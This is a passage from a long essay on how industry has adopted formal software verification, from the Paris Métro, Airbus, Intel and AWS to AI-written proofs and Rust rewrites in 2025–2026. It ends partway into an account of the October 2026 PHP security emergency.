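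Matra tested the safety-critical code only as part of the assembled system and ran no unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. The proofs assumed that the processor worked correctly, so the trains used a special processor that attached check codes to numbers to catch hardware errors.

*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that nobody found a bug in this software once the proof was complete, either in testing or after the line opened in October 1998. This claim comes from CLEARSY, the company that sells the main tool for the B method. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) also quotes an RATP official who said in April 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time." The word "almost" suggests a few early corrections. A serious failure on a busy driverless line would have been hard to hide, so the safety record is more certain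 than the claim of zero bugs.

RATP had good reasons to pay for the proofs. A driverless train has no driver to notice a wrong command, and any accident would have happened on RATP's own network. The proofs may not have raised the total cost. Ter Beek and colleagues describe how Siemens later adapted the Line 14 software for New York's Canarsie Line, where trains with and without the new equipment shared the track. Siemens concluded that development, including certification, had cost less than with conventional methods. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites a European project that estimated savings of about five times the cost, but this was a projection for one case.

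Suppliers could resell the proved software, so a city could benefit from it without hiring anyone who knew the B method. Alstom's Urbalis 400, a control system also developed using B, now runs on more than 100 lines worldwide.

### Track data and interlockings

Proved software can still cause an accident if someone enters the wrong speed limit for a curve. Every railway line has its own layout, gradients and signal positions, which the software reads from data files. Engineers used to check these files by hand or with programs written for a single line. They now write the rules the data must follow in B, and a general-purpose tool applies them to the files. Siemens first tried such a tool on data with three deliberately planted errors, and the tool found four errors.

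These checks have become standard practice on new metro and main lines, according to ter Beek and colleagues. In December 2025, CLEARSY (2025) described more than 260 checks on the data for Paris Line 6, which RATP planned to bring into service in early 2026. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) applies the approach to trackside data for the European standard train-control system. Checking data is easier to adopt than the full B method because it leaves the supplier's program unchanged.

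RATP had less success with B for interlockings, the systems that set the switches and signals so that two trains can't receive conflicting routes. It started to replace its old interlockings in 2001. Signaling engineers found B too far from the way they worked, and no supplier built interlockings with it. RATP therefore chose model checking, in which a program searches a model of the system for any sequence of events that breaks a safety rule. RATP ran model checking alongside conventional testing on Line 3bis in 2009 and then used it on Lines 1, 4, 8 and 12.

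Since 2010 RATP has also had its own method for proving safety properties of a supplier's finished code, no matter how the supplier developed it. A water company could in principle do the same with a controller, but few have the source code or the team of specialists they would need.

Even RATP could not replace everything quickly. Many of its interlockings used relays, electrically operated switches that can last for decades. Bonvoisin expected these to stay in service for many years, but estimated that the computers in the new interlockings would last no more than 20. RATP then began developing interlockings that combine new safety relays with formal proof of the circuit diagrams. ter Beek and colleagues list a 2024–2026 project to verify a family of relay-based interlockings at RATP. They also note that industrial use of the original B method has declined outside railways, partly because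 it requires so much expertise.

### Airbus and the cost of testing

Airliner software must satisfy the DO-178 standard. Under the 1992 version, DO-178B, engineers tested the program against every requirement and then showed that the tests had exercised all of the code. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that a project could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development, and that no fatal accident since 1992 had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. Airbus therefore had no obvious safety crisis to solve, but it wanted to verify software for less money.

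Airbus began using formal techniques to develop flight software in 2001, according to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues. One of them, called unit proof, replaces unit tests. An engineer writes down what must be true before and after each C function runs, and a tool tries to prove that the code complies. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. It must read a 32-bit status register exactly once and return "busy," "error" or "OK" depending on two of the bits. The proof covers all 4.3 billion possible values of the register, whereas a tester might try a few.

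The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems dates the use of unit proof on the A380 to 2002. DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative, so Airbus had to persuade the certification authorities to accept proofs in place of tests. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, a 2011 HCSS conference talk, says that this "was not a trivial matter." Airbus later used unit proof on the A400M and A350.

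Airbus also uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Some tools calculate with ranges instead of single values. If a sensor reading lies between 0 and 100, and the program doubles it and adds 5, the result must lie between 5 and 205, so the program can safely use it as a position in a table numbered 0 to 205. Astrée, which works this way, can prove that a large control program never divides by zero or reads outside a table. Other tools calculate the most memory a program's call stack can need, or the longest the program can take to run.

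These methods save money mainly when engineers have to verify a program repeatedly. Dassault, which makes business jets, tried static analysis on about 50,000 lines of flight-control software. An expert needed roughly a month to set up the analysis, about as long as the manual check it replaced, so Dassault saved no time on the first release. After that, other engineers could mostly rerun the analysis themselves, which saved about a month per release.

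### DO-333 and the CompCert compiler

A formal-methods group began work on new guidance in 2005. RTCA published the *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, known as DO-333, on December 13, 2011, alongside a new version of the main standard. Companies could then replace some tests with proofs without negotiating a special exception.

DO-333 also had to replace the rule that tests must exercise all of the code, since a proof doesn't run anything. A company that uses proof has to do four things instead:

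- prove every requirement in question and justify the assumptions behind each proof
- check that the requirements say what happens for every possible input
- show that data doesn't flow anywhere the design didn't intend
- look for code that serves no requirement, which still takes a manual review

A proof about C code doesn't cover the compiled program, so Airbus had to analyze the compiled program too. CompCert, the verified compiler, could remove much of this work. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (2011) evaluated it for the most critical class of flight software. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues wrote the paper while working for Airbus, Inria and a laboratory in Toulouse.

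The nuclear industry was the first to use CompCert. Leroy, Blazy and their co-authors (2018) describe how the engine maker MTU used it to earn certification credit under IEC 60880, the standard for the most safety-critical software in nuclear power plants. MTU's program controls diesel engines for emergency generators, so this is one of the few documented uses of a verified tool in civilian power infrastructure.

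Brahmi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Airbus was moving the CompCert compiler into working projects. They said one of the next large projects to use their new development process would be the main computer of the ATR turboprop, a regional airliner from a company that Airbus co-owns. In March 2026 CompCert's developers announced that it had qualified for the new generation of that computer. This was the first time an aircraft project could claim credit under DO-178C and DO-333 for its choice of compiler. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* explains that such credit lets a company drop, reduce or automate some of the required checks.

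CompCert took about 15 years to get from its first evaluation to its first certification credit in an aircraft, although a working version with a proof existed the whole time, so most of the delay fell in the product stage. The developers called the qualification "a huge effort." A company using CompCert in another aircraft can build on this work but will still have to justify its use in its own project.

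### Intel's division fault

Intel's Pentium processor, launched in 1993, gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, noticed errors in his research calculations in June 1994 and made the fault public in October.

The Pentium divided in steps, much like long division on paper. At each step it multiplied the remainder r by 4, looked up a digit q between −2 and 2 in a table, and subtracted q times the divisor d:

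new r = 4r − qd

The method works only if r stays between −⅔d and ⅔d. If r is close to ⅔d, 4r is close to 2⅔d, so q has to be 2 to bring the remainder back to about ⅔d. Five entries in the Pentium's table held 0 instead of 2. When a calculation reached one of them, the chip subtracted nothing, and the remainder became too large for later digits to correct.

Intel estimated that the error affected one in nine billion random divisions. A million random tests would have had about one chance in 9,000 of exposing it. An attempt to prove that r stays within its limits would have failed at the faulty entries.

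Intel at first offered new chips only to customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. After weeks of bad publicity, and after IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip, Intel offered a replacement to anyone who asked. In January 1995 it announced a $475 million charge. Unlike a browser maker, Intel could not fix the product it had already sold with a software update, so the error became very expensive once customers refused to accept it.

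Chipmakers took up formal checking within a year or so. In 1995 AMD, Intel's main competitor, worked with outside researchers on a machine-checked proof of division in its K5 processor. Intel built up its own teams, and for the Core i7, launched in 2008, formal verification became the main check on the part of the chip that executes instructions. The engineers needed nobody's permission, and arithmetic, like cryptography, has an exact specification. One design also goes into millions of chips, so even an expensive proof adds little to the price of each.

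SRI International's *Formal Methods Program* (2025), a set of slides, states that chipmakers verify microprocessors "almost routinely" and lists Intel among the companies that use formal methods in development. SRI, a research institute, sells this kind of work, and the slides describe real-time operating systems in the same terms, which is hard to reconcile with the short list of known seL4 products. The claim about microprocessors is more plausible for arithmetic units than for whole processors. The slides also list Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws disclosed in 2018 that let a program read secrets it shouldn't be able to access. Both rely on timing leaks, which a proof that a chip divides correctly doesn't cover.

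### Amazon's cloud services

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out computing power and storage. Its services run on many computers at once, and the hardest bugs depend on the order in which messages arrive. If three computers each take five steps, those steps can occur in 756,756 different orders even if no computer fails, and ordinary tests try only a few of them.

AWS engineers have used formal specification and model checking since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 article. They described a service's design in TLA+, a mathematical language for systems with many parts, then used a model checker to search the possible orders of events for one that broke a rule. They found design errors this way before anyone had written the code.

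Many engineers struggled with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than programming. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a 2025 article by Amazon engineers Brooker and Desai, explains that AWS has therefore been developing a second language, P, since 2019. An engineer using P describes a service as a set of simple machines that send one another messages, which is how most AWS developers already think about their work.

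One team used P for a major change to S3, Amazon's storage service. Previously, a customer who replaced a file and read it straight away could get the old version. The team wanted every read to return the latest version without slowing the service down. Model checking exposed several design errors early, and AWS introduced the change in 2020.

A correct design doesn't guarantee correct code. Since 2023 AWS has also had a tool that compares the logs of running systems with the P description, but it checks only those runs. Most of this work is therefore not formal verification in the strict sense. AWS reserves proofs about code for a few critical parts, such as the barrier between a customer's virtual machine and the computer it runs on. For Cedar, a language in which customers specify who may do what, engineers proved security properties of a version written in Dafny, a programming language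 with a built-in proof tool. Customers use a Rust version, which AWS tests by comparing its outputs with those of the Dafny version. Amazon's newer ML-KEM proofs apply directly to the code that ships.

AWS's engineers emphasize speed as much as safety. In the Aurora database, they used formal models to find a way to cut the messages needed to complete a transaction across several computers from two round trips to one and a half. A proof also let them safely use faster code for RSA, a common encryption method, that could handle up to 94% more operations on one of Amazon's processors. Without the proof, engineers might have considered such an aggressive change too risky. For a company with so many servers, these savings can justify the work even if the proofs never prevent a failure.

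Brooker and Desai report excellent returns but give no failure rates from before and after adoption, so outsiders can't judge how much more reliable the services became. They also admit that formal tools remain hard to learn and that universities rarely teach the basics.

AWS has almost no installation stage. It writes the software, owns the servers and can replace a component without asking its customers.

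### Did regulation speed adoption?

Railways and aviation are the most heavily regulated of the four industries, and suppliers there have proved large amounts of working code, but the rules mostly came after the first uses. Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened three years before EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, first appeared in 2001. Airbus used unit proof on the A380 nine years before DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal methods. Intel and Amazon had no such rules to follow.

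Permission alone also had a limited effect. NASA's *DO-333 case studies* reports that companies were expected to need further guidance, and in 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to prepare examples. In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues wrote that most makers of flight software still used informal specifications and hand-written tests. Even at Airbus, formal techniques had appeared only "here and there," and verification accounted for about 70% of development costs. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Two medium-sized projects were on course for a 50% productivity gain, though Airbus had no firm measurements yet.

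DO-333 may have helped smaller companies more than Airbus, since they would have found it harder to negotiate an exception. Neither DO-333 nor EN 50128 makes proof compulsory, but EN 50128 goes further and "highly recommends" formal methods for the two highest safety levels, so a supplier that prefers other techniques has to justify them.

Regulation probably did more by making weak evidence unacceptable. DO-178 requires so much testing that a proof can pay for itself by replacing some of it. A controller maker that has always tested lightly has no such costs to cut, so a proof is an extra expense. French rules for urban railways have required an independent safety assessment since 2002. Unlike a standard for new software, they apply to systems already in service as well as new ones.

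The same demand for evidence can discourage changes to older products. Engineers who replace part of a certified program have to verify the affected functions again, even if the new part is plainly better. Verification tools for flight software are also approved only for particular settings on a particular type of machine, so Airbus had to keep obsolete computers running, or simulate them, to maintain its older software. In 2018 Airbus planned to use its new process on all new projects but was considering it for only some of the older ones.

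## AI-written proofs and rewrites in 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, people wrote most of the proofs for verified trains, aircraft and kernels, although tools filled in many of the easy steps. This labor limited formal verification to small programs and to organizations with a lot to lose. In 2026, AI agents wrote far longer proofs within weeks, and one engineer supervised an AI rewrite of half a million lines in 11 days. Most older estimates of the cost of the production stage are now too high, by an amount that depends on what the proof has to show.

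### Proof effort and program size

The rule in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* that proof effort grows with the square of code size combines three observations from a small number of projects. Effort grows in line with the length of the proof, the length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification, and the specification grows in line with the code. If seL4's 10,000 lines and 20 person-years are the base, a program of n lines needs

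E = 20 × (n / 10,000)² / s

person-years of proof work, where s is how many times faster AI makes the work. A program of 100,000 lines needs the 2,000 person-years mentioned earlier, or 200 with a tenfold speed-up. Even then, forty people would take five years if they could divide the work perfectly.

| Lines of code | Person-years by hand | With a 10-fold speed-up | With a 100-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
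| 10,000 (seL4) | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 40,000,000 (Linux) | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

The quadratic growth probably occurs because each operation has to preserve every invariant, and a larger program has more of both. Ten operations and ten invariants make 100 combinations to check, while twenty of each make 400.

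Under this rule, a 100-fold speed-up lets a team prove only ten times as much code in the same time. The essay assumed that no one would put in more than 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort behind the Linux kernel. This gave a limit of around 500,000 lines with a tenfold speed-up and a million lines with a hundredfold one. The essay described speed-ups of three to ten times as the most plausible for the next few years.

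The calculation is based on a single project and leaves out the work of writing the specification. seL4 may also be an unusually hard case, because the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another. A program made of independent parts should take much less work to prove, since engineers only have to check the combinations within each part.

### The first measured speed-ups

Language models make convincing mistakes. In ordinary programming a person has to notice them, but a proof checker rejects a faulty proof automatically and the model can try again. In December 2025, Kleppmann (2025) used this argument in *Prediction* to forecast that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, adds that nobody needs to read the proof, because its elegance doesn't matter once the statement is right.

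Langley mentions two exceptions. Engineers have to organize a proof so that a small change to the code doesn't break all of it, and a very complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory. AI may make the first problem less serious, because a model can repair a broken proof or write a new one. That would ease the maintenance burden that has discouraged vendors from using verified code.

The early results still depended on experts. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps alone but needed a person to manage the project. Lean (2026), the organization behind a proof checker of the same name, reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify the rules that the programming language Move uses to prevent misuse of memory. Claude handled the routine cases and repairs, but a person had to devise the new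 proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls took two days.

Zoe Paraskevopoulou had Claude write all the proof code for a step in CertiRocq, a verified compiler. The step names every intermediate result, so that `f(g(x) + 1)` becomes `a = g(x)`, then `b = a + 1`, then `f(b)`. Claude had to prove that this never changes what a program does. It adapted a 4,200-line proof that experts had written over several months for a related step.

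Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives a comparison from the Monad blockchain, where engineers proved by hand in July 2025 that every accepted transaction can pay its fees. A transaction that couldn't pay would halt the network.

| Proof | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move's memory rules, 39,000 lines | 5 to 6 months (estimate) | 27 working days |
| CertiRocq step, about 6,000 lines | Several months for the related proof | 94.5 hours |
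| Monad's fee rule | 4 person-weeks | Under 1 person-week (estimate) |

Sergey's project went four or five times faster with AI, and Category expects at least a fourfold speedup. The CertiRocq comparison is less clear, because the experts had to invent a technique that Claude could then copy. All three fit the essay's range of three to ten times. None of the projects put a newly verified component into a product. The Monad proof, for example, covers a mathematical model of the blockchain's rules but not the code that implements them.

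### Fuzz tests as theorems

A much larger result followed on October 22, 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem to prove security properties of existing open-source libraries. They began with OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source software by fuzzing it. Each library in OSS-Fuzz comes with small test programs that pass the fuzzer's bytes to some part of the library. A typical one looks like this invented example:

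```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_image(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer can try only some of the possible inputs, but Anthropic and Theorem turned each fuzz test into a theorem about all inputs shorter than 64 MB. The compiled program must exit normally on all of them, without a crash, a memory fault or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The library's developers had already chosen which functions to test, so nobody had to write a new description of what the library should do.

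Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a long-established proof checker, checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points (the places where a test calls into a library) in 123 libraries. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The total is about 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines, perhaps because that count includes more of what Claude wrote along the way. Neither figure is a good measure of difficulty, since Claude had no reason to be brief and proofs about machine code have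 to account for every instruction.

The theorems are about compiled programs, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. Working with compiled programs also avoids the biggest practical objection to many earlier projects, that somebody had to rewrite the software in a language suited to the proof tools.

Trying to prove the theorems also exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. A program that crashes on some input cannot be proved safe, and an AI that works out why its proof fails will often find that input. Claude found a buffer overflow this way in libexpat, a widely used library that reads XML files, and wrote fixes for the bugs it found. A fix to the C source helps everyone who later installs the fixed version, whatever processor they use.

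Anthropic benefits from a good result because it sells Claude, but outsiders can check much of the result. The company published proofs for the targets that needed no code changes, specifications for the targets it couldn't prove, and parts of the system that users have to trust. Attackers could use a proof about a repaired library to find where the unrepaired version fails, which may be one reason the company withheld some proofs.

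### Limits of the 239 theorems

The 239 theorems assume that each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, under a mathematical model of Linux. They also assume static linking, which means the program contains its own copy of every library it uses. Most programs instead load shared libraries when they start, and many run several threads at once. Because they assume a single thread, the theorems don't rule out errors in which one thread shortens a buffer after another has checked its length.

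A theorem also covers only what its test does. The test above calls `parse_image` but not `save_image`, so the theorem gives no assurance about saving files. It also doesn't cover calls to `parse_image` with settings that the test never uses.

The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a relatively simple set of instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them to glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, rather than musl, the smaller one used in the proofs. The verified programs are therefore mostly not the ones in production use. The proofs are still good evidence about the shared C source, because a loop that never runs past its buffer on RISC-V will usually behave the same way on other processors. They don't guarantee that it will, because the compiler may produce quite different code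 for another processor.

### Why crash-freedom costs less than correctness

Suppose a pump controller adds up the bytes of a message to check that it has arrived intact:

```c
uint32_t sum = 0;
for (size_t i = 0; i < length; i++)
    sum += data[i];
```

To prove that this code can't crash, an engineer has to show that `data` holds at least `length` bytes and that `i` stays below `length` whenever the loop reads a byte. The proof doesn't depend on the value of `sum`. If a programmer had typed `sum = data[i]` by mistake, the controller would check only the last byte of each message, but the proof would still succeed.

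A correctness proof must also cover `sum`. The engineer needs an invariant that `sum` equals the total of the first `i` bytes, and a specification of how the protocol defines the total, including what happens when it no longer fits in 32 bits. Another program would need different invariants and another specification. But crash-freedom means the same thing for an image reader as for an XML parser, so Anthropic and Theorem could state it 239 times without learning what each library was for.

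The difference is smaller in some programs. For example, a decompressor may use a number from one table as a position in a second. To show that the program can't crash, Claude has to prove that the first table never contains a number too large for the second, which requires a fairly detailed account of how the program fills the first table.

The result is also a less direct test of the square rule than its size suggests, because the 239 targets are separate programs. If they were all the same size, then under the rule they would take 239 times the effort of one, while a single program of the same total length would take 239², or 57,121, times the effort. So 239 proofs in a few weeks don't show that anyone could verify one program of that combined length as quickly.

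Even so, the essay's practical advice now looks too pessimistic. It suggested zlib, a compression library of about 55,000 lines, as a candidate for a major verification project. By its rule, the proof would take about 605 person-years by hand, or 60 with a tenfold speed-up. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. The kernel uses a cut-down zlib, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The rule would give only five person-years for a 5,000-line version, but Claude completed the zlib proof alongside the 239 other theorems.

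A proof that one large program, of several hundred thousand lines, meets a full specification would be a much better test of the rule.

### Proofs for x86 and Arm

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a program linked to glibc and built for x86, the processor family in most servers and PCs. Two security companies, Zellic and V12, had started the project only in mid-September. The proof covers the program from when Linux starts it until it exits, and Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

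Leip's comparison of glibc with musl shows why Anthropic and Theorem chose the easier target. Before it reaches its own first line, a plain C program executes about ten times as many different instructions on x86 with glibc as on RISC-V with musl. The function `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps in musl on RISC-V. The version that glibc selected on the test machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because its programmers optimized it for speed.

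The x86 proof applies only if the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine and the kernel grants certain requests for memory. The theorem also allows the program to get stuck or crash during glibc's startup, as long as it does nothing forbidden first. Leip describes the release as a research preview, so it is unlikely to be used in a product yet. Still, the release suggests that the restriction to RISC-V may not last long.

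Google DeepMind's work on phone software came closer to production use. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) announced in *AlphaProof Code* on November 10 that their AI agents had proved security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The proofs cover its machine code for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in nearly all phones. They show, among other things, that an attacker who steals a phone's current keys can't decrypt earlier messages, and that the conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

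Like Microsoft with SymCrypt, Chaudhuri and colleagues proved properties of code that was already in use, so almost no work remains to turn it into a product or install it. This is the clearest case so far of a large AI-written proof about production software. The proofs will stop applying as Signal changes the code unless somebody updates them, and they don't cover the rest of the app.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which is more than twice the length of seL4's code. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted only proofs that Lean had checked against the version of them that a person had approved.

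AI-written proofs also let developers attempt projects that would have seemed impractical before. Verified Garbage (2026) is a cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly code, the human-readable form of machine instructions. It includes every algorithm that pyca/cryptography, a popular Python library, uses, for six families of processors. Each algorithm has a Lean proof that it is correct and that its timing doesn't depend on secrets. A team of people could hardly have justified writing and proving each routine six times. The library's developers call it experimental, and they released it only on November 28, so it has no production record.

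### Rewriting old code in Rust

A rewrite in a memory-safe language offers a weaker guarantee than a proof of correctness, but AI has made such rewrites much faster. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves much of the responsibility for memory safety to the programmer. One engineer supervising Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days. At the 2024 industry estimate of $1,000 a line, a rewrite of that size would cost about $535 million.

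Bun was well suited to a fast rewrite because it runs on ordinary computers, where engineers can compile and test a new version within minutes, and its own developers decide what goes into the next release. The maker of a pump controller might have to test each change on physical equipment and then persuade a certifier that the new firmware still closes the valve in time. That could add a year of work, even if the translation took only eleven days.

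Google has tried the same approach on a smaller piece of software that it depends on but didn't write. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how its engineers used AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library for reading and writing GIF images, in Rust. An image library is a good candidate because it handles files from untrusted sources, as the pump controller's network code handles messages. It also has a small, stable interface, so a Rust version can be a drop-in replacement. Google can switch its own products, but every other company that uses giflib has to decide separately whether to switch.

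A translation into Rust isn't automatically memory-safe, which is why the method matters. Suppose the C code reads the byte at position `i` after a pointer `p`. A literal translation looks like this:

```rust
let byte = unsafe { *p.add(i) };
```

If `i` is too large, the program still reads memory it shouldn't. A skilled Rust programmer would pass the data with its length attached and write:

```rust
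let byte = data[i];
```

The program now stops if `i` is out of range. But the translator has to work out the length of the data, which in C may be stored in another variable or file, or known only to a programmer.

In 2024 DARPA, the agency that funded the seL4 helicopter, started TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a program to automatically translate C into the kind of Rust a skilled developer would write. It combines language models with older methods of analyzing code. TRACTOR is a research program, so vendors would still have to adopt its tools and ship the results. Its original premise, that large-scale translation is too expensive to do by hand, has held up well. The open question is now how to establish that the new code does the same job as the old.

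Tests can catch many differences, and the developers can also run both versions on the same random inputs and compare the results. Anthropic and Theorem did this with an interpreter for part of Python, which Claude wrote in Rust along with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. They compared it with CPython, the standard interpreter, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining mismatches, about 850, all came from known edge cases. Any of these differences would still be a bug for someone whose program depended on the result, and the interpreter can't replace CPython because it covers only part of Python.

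Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, tried to combine a rewrite with a proof for a piece of the Linux kernel. The C original contained CVE-2024-53104, a memory fault in the USB camera driver. Engineers translated the code into Rust and used Aeneas to turn the Rust into Lean. They completed a machine-checked proof of the part that concerns the fault, but the full theorem still depends on four smaller statements they had not proved, so this remains a trial that nobody has a reason to ship yet. Loops caused much of the difficulty, because Aeneas translates them into a form that doesn't allow the usual proof by induction.

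Any rewrite in Rust also relies on Rust's standard library, where Microsoft's researchers found memory faults. Amazon and the Rust Foundation have run a public contest since November 2024 to prove that library safe. They divide the work into challenges, such as showing that a group of functions never misuses memory, and offer prizes for solutions. Like the libsignal proofs, the contest's proofs concern code already in production, since nearly every Rust program uses the library. If a contestant finds a fault, the fix comes in a new version of Rust, but a device gets it only after its manufacturer recompiles the firmware and the owner installs the update.

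### The specification bottleneck

By the autumn of 2026, the debate had largely moved from whether AI could write proofs to what the proofs meant. In September, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported that Claude had described one of the company's software kits in Lean and TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct. In their view, now that proofs are easy to produce, the bottleneck is the specifications and the mathematical models of the code. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in both, but readers don't have to trust them to accept their examples.

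An AI may prove things about a model that doesn't match the real program. When researchers asked Claude to describe the system etcd in TLA+, it essentially returned a textbook description of the algorithm etcd uses. In a model of another system, ZooKeeper, the AI stored votes in a set, but the real code stores one vote per voter and overwrites it. If a computer changes its vote from A to B, the real system keeps only B, while the model keeps both. A proof about the model could then rely on a vote that the computer had withdrawn. On the researchers' benchmark, leading AIs scored nearly 100% for correct TLA+ syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

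Proofs about machine code largely avoid this problem because they rely on a fixed description of the processor instead of the AI's reading of the program. That is a good reason to prefer Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's methods, even if their proofs are longer.

The other problem is that a program can meet its specification without doing its job. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, for data under 1 GiB. A program that leaves the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy that specification, though it compresses nothing. The converted library also passed zlib's tests, which such a program would fail. Claude proved a stronger statement about the kernel's zlib, one that tied the program to the published format.

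A specification can also contain an impossible assumption, from which any claim can be proved. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. Researchers gave the systems the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) = 9 × 3^x. One system declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable. In another study, an AI agent wrote Lean statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but had the right meaning only 60.5% of the time.

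Keles agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but likewise warns that verified systems still have bugs, some of them outside any specification. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs every Lean program. The proof about zlib was correct, but a fault in the runtime can still expose the program to attack.

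How much the specification bottleneck matters depends on the purpose of the proof. To rule out memory faults, a manufacturer can prove the same statement for every product, and AI has already made that kind of proof much cheaper. To show that a controller never opens a valve at the wrong moment, someone has to define which moments are wrong. Suppose an AI writes the rule "if the pressure is above 8 bar and the sensor reports a fault, keep the valve closed," but the plant needs the valve closed in either case. The proof checker will accept the rule. A second AI might also miss the mistake, since in one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. An engineer who knows the plant would probably catch it, but only if the manufacturer asks them to read the specification before the firmware ships.

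## The PHP emergency of October 2026 and the time it takes to install a fix

Once a vendor has built a verified component into a product, operators still have to install it. There is little direct evidence on how long that takes, because so few operators have done it. The closest available evidence comes from security patches. A patch is a finished replacement from the original supplier, usually free and with the same interface as the old code, so the operator only has to install it. If operators take months to install patches, they are unlikely to be quicker with a verified replacement, which needs more testing.

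In October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, released an emergency fix for two critical flaws. The release was a large test of how quickly people install a fix. Governments and newspapers told everyone to hurry, and few verified components will ever get as much publicity.

### From the first signs to the fix

PHP programmers rarely manage memory themselves, but the interpreter that runs their programs is written in C. Both flaws were memory faults in the interpreter, and either could let a stranger run code on a server.

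A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while repairing a problem that an outside audit had found. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the fix was delayed and calls the delay "a structural failure." Nobody knew of a practical attack, and every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stopped and restarted for months.

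AI-assisted audits ended the stalemate. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Calif had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). Pearlman also reports that the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines. It took ten weeks after the foundation made it the top priority.

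During those weeks the developers secretly gave the fix to large web hosts and software distributors so that they could prepare their updates. This removed most of the product stage. Secrecy held until about 15:00 UTC on October 20, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' catalog numbers began to circulate online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack, and that the foundation says the software company Chainguard released packages containing the fix early, on October 21, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting for it.

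PHP published the fix at 14:00 UTC that day, a day earlier than planned. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that banks in Japan went offline.

### Attacks before the fix

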